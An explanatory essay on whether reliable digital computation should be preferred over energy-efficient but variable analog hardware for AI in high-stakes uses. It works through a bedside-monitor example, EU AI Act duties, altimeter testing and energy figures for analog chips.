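# When reliable digital computation should be preferred for AI in high-stakes uses

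## How digital and analog hardware run a neural network

A neural network, the type of program behind most present-day AI, can run on digital or analog chips. A digital chip represents every number as a string of 0s and 1s, while an analog chip represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage or a current. Almost all AI so far has been digital, and Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues (2026), in *The ethics of analog AI*, remark that many people are surprised to learn of an alternative. The main advantage of analog chips is energy efficiency. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, cite projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia A100, a digital AI processor from 2020, for models that fit on the analog chip. The main drawback is that an analog chip's output depends slightly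 on the individual chip and on its temperature and age.

Engineers and ethicists disagree about whether this drawback should keep analog hardware out of aircraft, medical devices, vehicles and other high-stakes uses. A use is high-stakes when a wrong output can endanger human life, health, property or the environment. These four categories come from the US standards agency NIST, which uses them to define a safe system in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework for managing AI risk. NIST gives the most urgent priority to risks of serious injury or death. The European Union's AI Act has a broader high-risk class, which, as Kiener and colleagues point out, includes uses that can significantly affect fundamental rights. A film recommender falls outside both definitions, and few people would care if two copies ranked the same films a little differently.

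### One layer, one small sum

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by W, a table of numbers called weights, which the network learned in training. The result, y = Wx, is a matrix-vector product. Each output in y is the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. A simple function then transforms the outputs before they go to the next layer. Large models need billions of these multiplications and additions, so hardware designers concentrate on them.

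A single output with two inputs is enough to show how the hardware differs. Suppose a bedside monitor computes a score from a patient's heart rate and blood oxygen, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sounds an alarm when the score is above zero. The weights are 0.5 for heart rate and −0.4 for blood oxygen, so a faster heart rate raises the score and more oxygen lowers it. For inputs of 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.16, so the alarm sounds.

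### The digital route

Digital hardware uses bits because of noise. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction*, a lecture on computer hardware, starts with a system without bits, in which a voltage between 0 and 1 V represents the brightness of a point in a picture. Each circuit in a chain should pass the voltage on unchanged, but small manufacturing differences and changes in the surroundings add a small error. The new voltage is also valid and represents a slightly different picture, so later circuits can't separate the error from the signal, and errors accumulate as the chain grows.

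A digital circuit uses only two ranges of those voltages, one for 0 and one for 1. In the lecture's worked example, a circuit must send a 0 as 0.5 V or less and a 1 as 3.5 V or more, while the receiving circuit must accept anything up to 1 V as a 0 and anything from 3 V upwards as a 1. If a 0 is sent at 0.4 V and picks up 0.3 V of interference, it arrives at 0.7 V and still counts as a 0. The receiving circuit then produces a new output voltage within the sending limits, so the interference is not passed on. The 0.5 V gap between the sending and receiving limits is called the noise margin. As long as the noise at each step stays within this margin, it does not build up along the chain, however long the chain is.

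In a 2021 column for *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*, Matthew Marinella of Sandia National Laboratories described the reliability of a digital chip as typically all or nothing. In normal operation, the same input gives the same result. Occasionally a bit flips, and the chip either corrects the error or may crash.

Bits do bring rounding, because a fixed number of bits can represent only a fixed set of numbers. The usual format for training is 32-bit floating point, or FP32, which works like scientific notation in base two. Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, give its layout as

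n = (−1)^s × (1 + m) × 2^(e − 127),

where one bit, s, holds the sign, eight bits hold the exponent e, and 23 bits hold the fraction m. The monitor's weight of −0.4 becomes −1.6 × 2^−2, so s is 1, e is 125, and m is the closest available value to 0.6. The stored number misses −0.4 by about six billionths. FP32 covers magnitudes from roughly 10^−38 to 10^38, typically far more than a trained network needs.

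An 8-bit integer, or INT8, has only 256 possible values, the whole numbers from −128 to 127. Engineers quantise a network, or convert its numbers to a coarser format such as INT8, by choosing a scale, dividing each number by it and rounding to the nearest whole number. *GPU-Accelerated INT8 Quantization for KV Cache Compression in Large Language Models* (2026) sets the scale to the largest magnitude in a group of numbers divided by 127, which limits the rounding error to half the scale. For the monitor's weights, the scale is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039, so 0.5 becomes 127 and −0.4 becomes −102, which represents −0.4016. With a scale of 1/127 for the inputs, 0.8 and 0.6 become 102 and 76.

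The chip then works entirely in whole numbers: 127 × 102 − 102 × 76 = 5,202. Multiplying by the two scales gives a score of 0.161, compared with the exact 0.160. The total 5,202 does not fit in eight bits, so the hardware adds the products in a wider integer accumulator. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) identifies the accumulator's design as what matters for agreement between different digital platforms. INT8 takes a quarter of the memory of FP32 and uses about a twentieth of the energy for each multiplication and addition, the latter according to figures collected by Abushahla and colleagues.

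### The analog route

*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes an analog computer as a collection of physical elements, each of which performs one mathematical operation, wired together into a model of the problem. Many earlier machines of this type solved differential equations. The AI chips in dispute use a narrower method called analog in-memory computing, which carries out a network's multiplications with voltages and currents inside the memory cells that store its weights. Much of the saving comes from leaving the weights in place. An ordinary computer has to move them from memory to processor, which Karfakis and Gupta note can take more time and energy than the arithmetic.

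The cells sit in a grid, one at each crossing of a row wire and a column wire. Each cell holds its weight as a conductance, G, which measures how easily current flows through it. When the row carries a voltage V, the cell multiplies it by the weight, because Ohm's law gives a current I = G × V. All the cells in a column feed the same wire, which adds their currents, because by Kirchhoff's current law the current flowing out of a junction equals the sum of the currents flowing in. *ROMER* (2026), a paper on language models in analog memory, describes such an array as computing the whole matrix-vector product in a single step.

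A conductance cannot be negative, so designers often give each weight a pair of cells and subtract one from the other. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden (2026), in *RACE-AIMC*, simulate cells that range from 133 to 233 microsiemens (µS, a unit of conductance) with a read voltage of 0.3 V. On that scale the monitor's weight of 0.5 is a pair of cells at 233 and 133 µS, and its weight of −0.4 is a pair at 133 and 213 µS. The inputs 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.24 V and 0.18 V. The currents, in microamperes (µA), are then:

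- positive column: 233 × 0.24 + 133 × 0.18 = 79.86 µA
- negative column: 133 × 0.24 + 213 × 0.18 = 70.26 µA

The difference is 9.6 µA. A weight of 0.5 with a full input of 0.3 V would give 30 µA, so 9.6 µA represents 0.16, the exact score.

Analog hardware needs a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) to turn each input into a voltage or a pulse, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) to turn the column current back into bits. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) models a circuit in which the column current drives an oscillator, which emits pulses at a rate proportional to the current, and a digital counter counts them.

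Most chips called analog are therefore partly digital, and often largely so. When a layer is too big for one grid, designers split it over several, convert each partial result, and add the results digitally. Karfakis and Gupta also use digital circuits for the first and last layers of every model and for the multiplications inside the attention mechanism of language models, because both numbers being multiplied there are produced only as the model runs. Ulmann and colleagues give a strong reason to keep signals in analog form from layer to layer, because converting the results can take more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself, a problem engineers call the "ADC wall". But noise and device variation would then affect the signals across many layers with nothing to correct them along the way, which is the same problem as in the MIT picture chain.

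### What goes wrong in an analog sum

Writing a weight is imprecise, so a cell with a target of 213 µS ends up somewhere near 213 µS. Reading is noisy, so the same cell passes a slightly different current each time. After writing, the conductance drifts, changing gradually as the chip ages. The converters are coarse because fine ones need a lot of area and energy. A small fraction of cells are stuck at the wrong value.

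According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), writing error and converter rounding outweigh the rest of these sources of error, though the size of each depends on the type of memory cell and the design around it. Manufacturing imperfections are random, so each chip has its own pattern of errors. Ulmann and colleagues conclude from this that engineers have to train a network, or at least fine-tune it, on the system that will run it, rather than train it once and copy its weights from chip to chip.

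A coarse converter can lose small signals. The monitor's two weights could produce any current from −60 to 60 µA, and a 6-bit converter divides that range into 64 steps of about 1.9 µA each. It rounds the first patient's 9.6 µA to five steps, or a score of 0.156, which is close enough to the exact score of 0.16. But it would round a current of 0.6 µA, which stands for a score of 0.01, to zero.

The next example ignores the converter and assumes that each weight is off by 3 per cent. Chip A stores the weight 0.5 as 0.485 and the weight −0.4 as −0.412. Errors of this size occur when the cells miss their targets by only a little over 1 per cent, because each weight is a small difference between two larger conductances. The first patient's score falls from 0.160 to 0.141, but the alarm still sounds.

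A second patient has inputs 0.5 and 0.6. The exact score is 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.010, which should set off the alarm. Chip A gives 0.2425 − 0.2472 = −0.005 and does not set it off. Chip B, from the same production line, happens to have the opposite errors, with weights of 0.515 and −0.388, so it gives 0.025. The table also includes a third patient, with inputs 0.484 and 0.6, whose exact score is even closer to zero.

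| Inputs | Exact score | Any INT8 chip | Analog chip A | Analog chip B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.160, alarm | 0.161, alarm | 0.141, alarm | 0.179, alarm |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.010, alarm | 0.012, alarm | −0.005, silent | 0.025, alarm |
| 0.484, 0.6 | 0.002, alarm | −0.0002, silent | −0.012, silent | 0.016, alarm |

A simple bound explains these results. If no weight is off by more than a fraction d, the score cannot change by more than d × (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂|), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and x₁ and x₂ the inputs. For the first patient, that limit is 0.03 × 0.64, or about 0.019, far too little to cancel a score of 0.160. For the second, it is 0.03 × 0.49, or about 0.015, which is more than the score itself. Whether a 3 per cent error can change the decision therefore depends on how close the patient's score is to the alarm threshold.

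### Precision, repeatability, accuracy and reliability

Arguments about analog hardware go astray easily because people use these four words for one another.

Precision is how finely a system represents or computes a number, so FP32 is more precise than INT8. In measurement science, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) instead defines *measurement precision* as how closely repeated measurements agree, and warns against using the term to mean accuracy. In theory, analog computing works directly with real numbers and never needs to round, as Kiener and colleagues observe, but in practice noise and imperfect components limit its precision. Ulmann and colleagues make a similar point about the idealised analog machines of computing theory, which seem able to solve problems that no digital computer can, but lose that ability once the computation has to withstand small disturbances.

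Limited precision is often good enough for neural networks. Marinella considers them well matched to the accuracy of analog systems, but would not want an analog system to calculate a bank balance.

Repeatability means that the same input gives the same output, on one device over time or across devices. The INT8 results in the table are repeatable, assuming every chip follows the same rounding rules. The two analog chips give different results for the second and third patients, so the analog monitor is not repeatable across devices. With read noise, even a single analog chip could give different results for the same input from one minute to the next.

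Accuracy is how often, or how closely, the outputs match the truth. The third row of the table shows how it differs from repeatability. Every INT8 chip fails to sound the alarm for that patient every time, although the exact model would sound it. Chip B does sound the alarm, because its errors happen to push its output in the right direction. The exact model may also be wrong about the patient, for example because its training data were poor, and an FP32 chip will then compute the wrong diagnosis despite its precision of seven significant digits.

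Conversely, an analog network can remain accurate without being repeatable. In simulations by Yousuf and Lueker-Boden, the best of six analog designs correctly classified 81.0 per cent of a standard set of small photographs, compared with 81.4 per cent for the digital original. Two chips that both score 81.0 per cent may misclassify different photographs.

NIST, following an international standard, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Reliability therefore depends on the stated requirement. A digital monitor that gives identical answers whenever it runs, but shuts down in a hot ambulance, is repeatable but unreliable. An analog monitor whose score varies by up to 0.015 is not exactly repeatable. It can still be reliable if the requirement is to sound the alarm at every exact score above 0.05, and if the variation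 stays within 0.015 throughout its service life.

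## The case for digital hardware as the default in critical uses

The main argument for digital hardware is that it is much easier to show that a monitor meets its safety requirement when every chip gives the same answer. An analog monitor can also meet the requirement, but someone has to verify this on every chip for as long as the chip is in use.

In a discussion of AI safety, Kiener and colleagues regard digital AI as "prima facie preferable" in critical domains, meaning preferable unless there are stronger reasons against it. They argue that its reliability and precision typically make it easier to keep a system behaving as expected and to update it safely. They also think it is easier to make digital AI follow particular values or rules, partly because engineers can trace the exact states a digital chip passes through between input and output. Analog signals vary continuously and carry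 noise, so their states are harder to determine and a second run may not repeat the first.

They would still allow analog hardware in critical uses, but with more frequent checks and recalibration, and clear limits on where and how people may use it. They prefer analog hardware where the main aim is to contain a powerful AI, because analog systems are harder to copy.

Repeatability also matters for responsibility. On a common philosophical view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they could reasonably have foreseen it. Kiener and colleagues point out that analog hardware can make this condition harder to meet. Suppose a hospital buys a monitor after seeing test results from chip B, which sounded the alarm for the second patient, but receives one with chip A, which did not. The hospital could hardly have foreseen the missed alarm.

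### The argument step by step

Kiener and colleagues give their reasons in a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument has four steps, and each depends on a factual premise.

1. Engineers can test one repeatable system and apply the results to every copy. The premise is that each copy computes the same outputs as the tested unit, and continues to do so as it ages.
2. After a failure, engineers can replay the logged input and watch the failure happen again. The premise is that the log holds everything that affects the output, including the software version, the settings and any random numbers.
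3. Before releasing a change, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same cases and inspect every difference. The premise is that the differences come from the change and not from the hardware.
4. Safety evidence for digital systems therefore costs less and covers more devices. The premise is that the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet in use, because copying a result does not make the original test any better.

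Repeatable hardware can save a lot of testing. If testers run one monitor on n independent cases and see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A monitor with failure rate p would pass all n cases with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. With 30,000 clean cases, the limit is 1 in 10,000. On repeatable hardware, this limit applies to every monitor of that version that serves similar patients, but on analog hardware it applies directly only to the tested chip, at its age and temperature during the test. Repeating the test on 1,000 analog chips would take 30 million runs, and the chips would still drift afterwards.

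Replay is hardest in close cases, which are also the most likely to need an investigation. If chip A misses the second patient's alarm, an investigator who replays the log on chip B will hear the alarm sound and may wrongly conclude that the monitor worked. Replaying the log on chip A is better, but read noise or drift may have changed the score since the incident. The INT8 monitor's failure with the third patient, by contrast, recurs on every chip and every run, so an engineer can trace it to the rounding.

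Hardware variation can also hide the effects of an update. Suppose an update changes 5 decisions out of 10,000. On repeatable hardware, only those 5 differ between the old and new versions, and an engineer can examine each one. If 1 per cent of decisions change between two runs of the same version, about 100 would differ even without the update, and the engineer has to repeat the runs many times to find the 5 that the update changed.

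Kiener and colleagues argue from general properties of the two kinds of hardware and do not compare actual systems, so their premises need separate evidence. Digital hardware satisfies those premises only when its designers also control details such as the order in which the chip adds numbers. Even then, the computation is repeatable only from the recorded numbers onward. A digital monitor still gets its heart-rate readings from a physical sensor, which is noisy and ages.

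The premise about test cases is the weakest of the four, and digital hardware does little to strengthen it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for systems that pose serious risks. The classical approach they describe also requires a nearly complete understanding of how each critical component behaves, which they consider out of reach for machine learning. On either kind of chip, we don't know how a network will respond to an untested input. Digital hardware makes it easier to apply test evidence to many devices, but that evidence may be limited.

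### Three articles of the EU AI Act

Kiener and colleagues apply their argument to three articles of the EU AI Act that set duties for high-risk systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

Article 9 covers risk management. In their reading, providers must identify hazards, set operating limits and verify over time that their controls work, all of which is easier when a system's behaviour does not vary. The article itself requires providers to continuously identify foreseeable risks, evaluate them and adopt measures against them throughout the system's life. Providers must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". One such threshold could be a limit of one missed alarm in 10,000, which a system can meet without giving identical outputs on every device. Digital hardware therefore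 makes it easier to produce the evidence Article 9 requires, but the article does not rule out variation.

Article 14 covers human oversight. Kiener and colleagues argue that operators must understand a system well enough to predict when to trust, slow or stop it, and that reproducible behaviour and consistent logs help them notice when it is working outside its intended scope. For analog systems whose behaviour varies by device or degrades under some conditions, they propose giving operators simple tolerances, on-the-spot checks and a clear procedure for escalating problems. They add that future analog systems built from brain-like modules might be easier to oversee than today's digital ones, though this remains speculative.

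Repeatability and oversight are less closely linked than advocates of digital hardware suggest. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people in charge can understand a system's capacities and limitations, spot anomalies, and override or stop it. A nurse watches one monitor and never compares its output with another chip's, so repeatable logs help a later investigator more than they help the nurse. If an analog monitor marks scores within 0.015 of the threshold as uncertain, the nurse may be better placed to oversee it than a digital monitor that gives no warning of close cases.

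Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Kiener and colleagues expect that digital systems can more easily show stable accuracy under stress tests than analog ones. Makers of analog systems would have to show that their systems stay stable as they age and conditions change, that they resist physical interference, and that attackers cannot exploit the signals themselves.

Article 15 comes closest to requiring repeatability. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The words "in those respects" tie consistency to the level of performance, not to each output. Two analog chips that both classify 81 per cent of photographs correctly can satisfy such a rule even if they get different photographs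 wrong. A chip that drifts from 81 to 75 per cent would be less likely to satisfy it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) supports a similar reading, in which the article requires resilience against disruptions of performance.

Providers must also declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. For a digital system, they can measure one version and report the result, but for an analog system they need a figure that every chip will meet throughout its service life. To set that figure, they have to know how the worst chips perform as well as the average one.

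### When and where the duties apply

None of the three articles is binding yet. When Kiener and colleagues published their paper, the duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wanted the start to depend on when standards became available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

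The new dates depend on the use, and so does the way in which the duties reach it:

| Use | How the duties apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses such as employment, education and biometrics (Annex III) | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that count as high-risk (Annex I, Section A) | Directly, but the Commission may limit duties that other product law already covers | 2 August 2028 |
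| Machinery (moved to Annex I, Section B, in 2026) | Through new rules under machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft and cars (Annex I, Section B) | Through aviation and vehicle law | When those laws adopt matching requirements |

Articles 9, 14 and 15 of the AI Act will not apply directly to aircraft and cars, which are among the main examples in the dispute over analog hardware. The European Union expects the laws for these sectors to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course". For now, an argument based on the Act is much stronger for a medical device or a recruitment system than for an autopilot.

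The 2026 regulation leaves the wording of the three articles unchanged but adds a shortcut for cybersecurity. Products that meet the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, will count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Providers of analog systems could also use this shortcut if their products fall under that law. The extra work on physical signals that Kiener and colleagues foresee may then be more of a technical burden than a legal one.

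Under the grace period for older systems, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The grace period treats units of one model as interchangeable, much as the first step of the argument for digital hardware does. But it applies to models without significant design changes and does not mention identical outputs, so analog chips with different errors would probably still count as one model.

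### The Determinism Thesis

Kiener and colleagues defend a default that other considerations can override. A March 2026 paper goes much further. Its "Determinism Thesis" is that platform-independent inference is both necessary and sufficient for trustworthy AI. Inference means running a trained model, and it is platform-independent if the same model and input give exactly the same output on any hardware. The thesis would rule out all analog chips and any digital system whose output changes on another type of processor.

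Engineers can meet this condition, at least for some models. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) presents software that calculates in whole numbers and gets identical results on a central processor and a graphics processor. Anyone can check this by comparing digests, short fingerprints of the output that almost certainly change if even one bit changes. Pelloran, the company that developed the software, sells services for verifying AI outputs.

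A system can meet the condition and still be untrustworthy. A monitor that never sounds its alarm gives the same output on every platform, but no hospital should use it. The INT8 monitor's mistake with the third patient is subtler, but it is also the same on every platform. The newsletter article *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* argues that determinism helps engineers diagnose problems and regulators audit systems, but does not remove the unstable behaviour that worries people about AI.

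People who build such systems also expect more from them than determinism. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners in defence, telecommunications, insurance and other fields, who largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it is supposed to do, does so consistently, and does nothing else. Determinism helps with consistency but guarantees neither of the other two. The EU's expert group on AI set a broader standard of seven requirements, listed in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026). They include privacy, fairness and human oversight, and a perfectly repeatable system can violate all three.

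A defender could much more plausibly claim only that determinism is sufficient for checking that a particular model produced a particular output. If a company claims that an approved model rejected a loan application, an auditor can rerun the model and compare the results bit by bit. But a match only confirms which calculation took place, and the approved model may still have treated the applicant unfairly.

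Even this kind of check does not require platform independence. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that lets outsiders verify a language model's output by rerunning it. It treats the output as a function of the model, the chip architecture, the prompt, the random seed and the settings for choosing words. Because the architecture is one of the inputs, the auditor uses the same type of chip. EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here*, a blog post by the company behind the service, reports 10,000 test runs in which every output matched. The service guarantees identical outputs only on the same architecture, which is less than the thesis requires, but it still allows the verification that determinism is supposed to make possible.

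A weaker version of the necessity claim would require only that outputs be repeatable on some fixed type of chip. Many analog systems would still fail this requirement, since each chip has its own errors. But bounded variation can be enough for some safety evidence. If every analog monitor's score stays within 0.015 of the exact model's, a test of the exact model covers every chip for all scores above 0.05, even if no two chips give the same score.

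Such evidence is only as reliable as the bound. If testers sample 59 chips at random and all of them stay within the bound, they can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the production line does so, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. This might be enough for a low-risk product. To show in the same way that no more than 1 chip in 10,000 exceeds the bound, they would need to test about 30,000 chips. For that level of assurance, a manufacturer would do better to test every chip before sale or derive the bound from the physics of the device, and would still have to account for drift.

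Tolerances also weaken some checks that are easy when outputs must match exactly. If auditors accept any score within 0.015 of the expected one, they can miss a fault or a deliberate alteration that keeps the score inside this margin. If they require an exact match, they can detect any change to the model that alters even one bit of a tested result.

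## The case that hardware variability can be managed

Supporters of analog hardware can argue for its use in critical devices even though no two chips behave identically. Safety rules limit risk, and a device can stay within those limits without producing exactly the same outputs as another device of the same design.

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, accepts some risk of hardware failure. It sorts hazards into risk classes, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), and uses them to set the requirements for "an acceptable risk", according to *Automotive Safety*, a guide from the chip-design company Synopsys. For random hardware faults, the standard includes an acceptable number of failures in time, according to Synopsys' *Meeting Performance and Safety Requirements for ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. One failure in time is one failure per billion hours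 of operation. Digital chips also need this allowance because their bits occasionally flip.

Analog variation fits this scheme only in part, because a random fault affects a few devices, while write errors and drift affect every analog chip. A manufacturer therefore has to treat these errors and drift as normal behaviour and show that they stay small enough to be safe.

### An error budget for the monitor

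An analog bedside monitor can miss an alarm because the model itself is wrong, because normal variation cancels a score just above the threshold, or because the chip has strayed outside its tolerance. The share of emergencies it misses therefore cannot exceed

m + q + r,

where m is the share that the exact model misses, q is the share with scores so close to the threshold that permitted variation could silence the alarm, and r is the share that occur on a chip outside its tolerance.

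Suppose a safety requirement allows 10 missed alarms in 100,000 emergencies, and the exact model misses 6, leaving 4 that hardware errors may cause. From this allowance, the manufacturer can work out an error budget, which is how far a chip's scores may deviate from the tested model's without breaking the requirement. If 3 in 100,000 emergencies have exact scores between 0 and 0.015, chips may deviate by up to 0.015, as long as no more than 1 in 100,000 emergencies occurs on a chip outside that tolerance.

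The calculation's accuracy depends on the estimate of how many emergencies fall near the threshold, which can change when a hospital admits different patients. The calculation also counts emergencies as separate events, although a chip's errors persist. If a patient's score stays at 0.010 all night and the monitor contains chip A, the alarm may never sound, and taking more readings won't help much.

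Larger networks are often less fragile than this two-weight monitor. Suppose 100 weights contribute equally to a score, all in the same direction, and each is typically off by 3 per cent. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the score is typically off by 0.3 per cent. But if a temperature change shifts every weight by 3 per cent the same way, the errors don't cancel and the score is off by 3 per cent.

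Real chips have shown this tolerance. Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) tested an IBM chip on two speech tasks in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*. According to the review *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips*, a small keyword-spotting network matched the accuracy of its software version, and a transcription network with 45 million weights, spread over five chips, came close. However, Karfakis and Gupta found in simulations that analog errors can make a network unusable unless engineers correct for them.

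### What an altimeter can teach

Pilots and doctors already rely on instruments that vary and drift. One is the altimeter, for which US regulations set out detailed tests. It measures the outside air pressure, which falls with height, and converts it into an altitude in feet.

eCFR's *Altimeter system and altitude reporting equipment tests and inspections* requires a test within the 24 calendar months before a flight on instruments in controlled airspace. It also requires another test of the pressure system after someone opens it, with minor exceptions such as using a drain valve.

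Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a technician tests an altimeter by exposing it to the pressures of a series of altitudes, waiting at least a minute at each and comparing the reading with the correct height. The permitted error in either direction is 20 feet at sea level, 80 feet at 10,000 feet and 205 feet at 35,000 feet. Two altimeters that pass can therefore differ by as much as 410 feet at 35,000 feet.

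The technician then simulates a descent to check for hysteresis, a lag that makes the reading at a given height depend on whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. The difference between the two readings may not exceed 75 feet. The technician also tests for friction, leaks and a failure to return to the starting value. Finally, the technician writes the date and the highest tested altitude on the altimeter. The aircraft may not fly on instruments in controlled airspace above that altitude.

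Kiener and colleagues propose a similar approach for analog AI in critical uses, with regular checks and clear limits on use. But an altimeter is much simpler than a neural network. It has one main input, and its error is unlikely to jump between neighbouring test points, so a full test at 23 altitudes covers the whole range. For a network with only ten inputs, trying every combination of 23 values would take about 41 trillion tests, and a camera image can have millions of inputs.

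Small errors also affect the two devices differently. An altimeter error of 20 feet shifts the displayed height by 20 feet, but an error of 0.015 in a monitor's score may keep its alarm from sounding in an emergency. Displaying the score as well as the alarm would help, because a nurse could then see that a patient is close to the threshold.

Another difference is that the technician has a known pressure in the test equipment to compare against, but no instrument gives the true diagnosis of a new patient. Supporters of analog hardware can answer part of this objection, because to measure the hardware's deviation they need only the output of the exact digital model, which they can compute for any input.

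They can also test each memory array separately. Ideally, each column of an array computes a weighted sum of the row inputs, so 512 test inputs, each driving one row, would reveal all the weights in a 512-row array. The comparison with an altimeter is therefore much stronger for a single array than for a whole network. Converter rounding and errors that pass from layer to layer still make the network's final output hard to predict.

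Regulators have some experience with instruments too complex for a standard test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, manufacturers of altimeters with built-in computers can develop their own tests and specifications if the regulator accepts them. A similar rule could cover analog AI, but the regulator would have to decide which of the trillions of possible inputs the manufacturer should test.

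### When low power is a safety matter

Engineers accept variability because it can come with lower energy use, less heat, smaller devices and shorter delays, all of which can affect safety.

Heat limits how much power a brain implant can use. *BrainDistill* (2026) puts the limit at 15 to 40 milliwatts, because an implant that gives off more could warm the surrounding tissue by over 2°C and damage cells. Battery life is another constraint. *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026) compares the measured power of several controllers for implants that send electrical pulses into the brain. A controller similar to Nvidia's Jetson, a small AI computer, needed about 10,000 times as much power as the pulses. A low-power chip called Xylo, running a network that also reduced the stimulation, cut the whole system's power to about 0.57 milliwatts, low enough for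 a 5 watt-hour battery to last about a year of continuous use.

Both papers make a strong case for low power, but not for analog computing, because Xylo is a digital chip and *BrainDistill* reduces power by quantising its network. The quantised version loses less than 3 per cent of performance and is estimated to use less than a third of the FP32 version's power.

Analog components have shown promise for implants too. In *Single-trial detection of auditory cues from the rat brain using memristors*, Sbandati, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity in rats that had learned to associate a musical tone with a reward. Memristors, components whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to them, detected the brain's response to a single tone fast enough for an implant to intervene in real time.

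Drones and remote sensors often face similar limits. They cannot send data to a larger computer without a network link, and a heavier battery shortens a drone's flight. Even with a link, waiting for a remote answer can be dangerous, because a car travelling at 108 km/h covers three metres in a tenth of a second.

The argument for analog hardware is strongest when the power limit is fixed. Suppose an implant has enough power for either a small digital network that misses 30 seizures in 1,000 or a larger analog network. The larger network would miss 10 if computed exactly, and hardware variability adds at most 5 more. The analog implant would therefore miss at most 15, making it safer for patients even though its performance varies more from unit to unit. Whether engineers ever face this choice depends on how much energy analog chips actually save.

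### How much energy analog chips save

Chip designers usually express efficiency in TOPS/W, or trillions of operations per second per watt. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations. At 50 TOPS/W, a chip performs 50 trillion operations per joule of energy.

In *MEGATRON*, Nadalini, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) measured a chip that combines an analog array with programmable digital processors. The array reached 57.5 TOPS/W, but only when it processed many inputs together. With one input at a time, which is closer to how a bedside monitor works, it reached 18.9 TOPS/W. That is still more than five times the digital processors' maximum of 3.5 TOPS/W, although programmable processors are not the most efficient digital hardware.

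The team also modelled a larger version of the chip running one layer of a small language model. When generating text, this version was projected to be about 3.3 times as fast and 10.5 times as energy-efficient as the digital processors alone, largely because the weights would no longer have to come from external memory. The projections rest partly on measurements, but the actual chip holds only 2 million weights, fewer than the 3.5 million in that single layer.

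The circuits around an analog array can use much of a chip's power. *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro* (2025) describes a chip that detects spoken keywords. The digital controller accounts for 64.9 per cent of the chip's measured power consumption.

*Computing at the Edge Enabled by Indoor Photovoltaics and Ferroelectrics* (2026) warns that some published figures cover only the memory array and exclude the converters, which use a lot of power. It adds that slow external memory can keep a system well below its rated performance. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) calculates that an analog array is 24.9 times as energy-efficient as a digital multiplier, at 127.5 against 5.13 TOPS/W. This compares individual circuits, so a buyer can't use it to predict battery life.

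### Analog products in late 2026

The gap between circuit and system also appears in commercial products. EnCharge, a company that grew out of research at Princeton University, announced its EN100 accelerator in May 2025. Its chief executive cites 150 TOPS/W for matrix multiplication in publicly reported chips. In *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, Peddie (2026) calculates about 24 TOPS/W for the whole product from the EN100's specifications. By November 2026, EnCharge had published no price, shipment figures or benchmarks.

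TetraMem, another analog chip company, recently finished designing its MLX300 and sent it for manufacture, as Peddie (2026) reports in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*. So far, the chip's efficiency is only a target, but an earlier model, the MLX200, has passed tests on finished silicon.

Mythic already offers an analog chip, the M1. On its home page, *Accelerate AI Innovation Today*, the company advertises 100 times the performance per watt of a graphics processor. Mythic says its next product, Vanguard, is due in 2027 and will pair an analog chip with a digital one. Honda and Mythic are developing an analog chip for driver assistance and autonomous driving, and expect to test prototypes in vehicles by the late 2020s or early 2030s.

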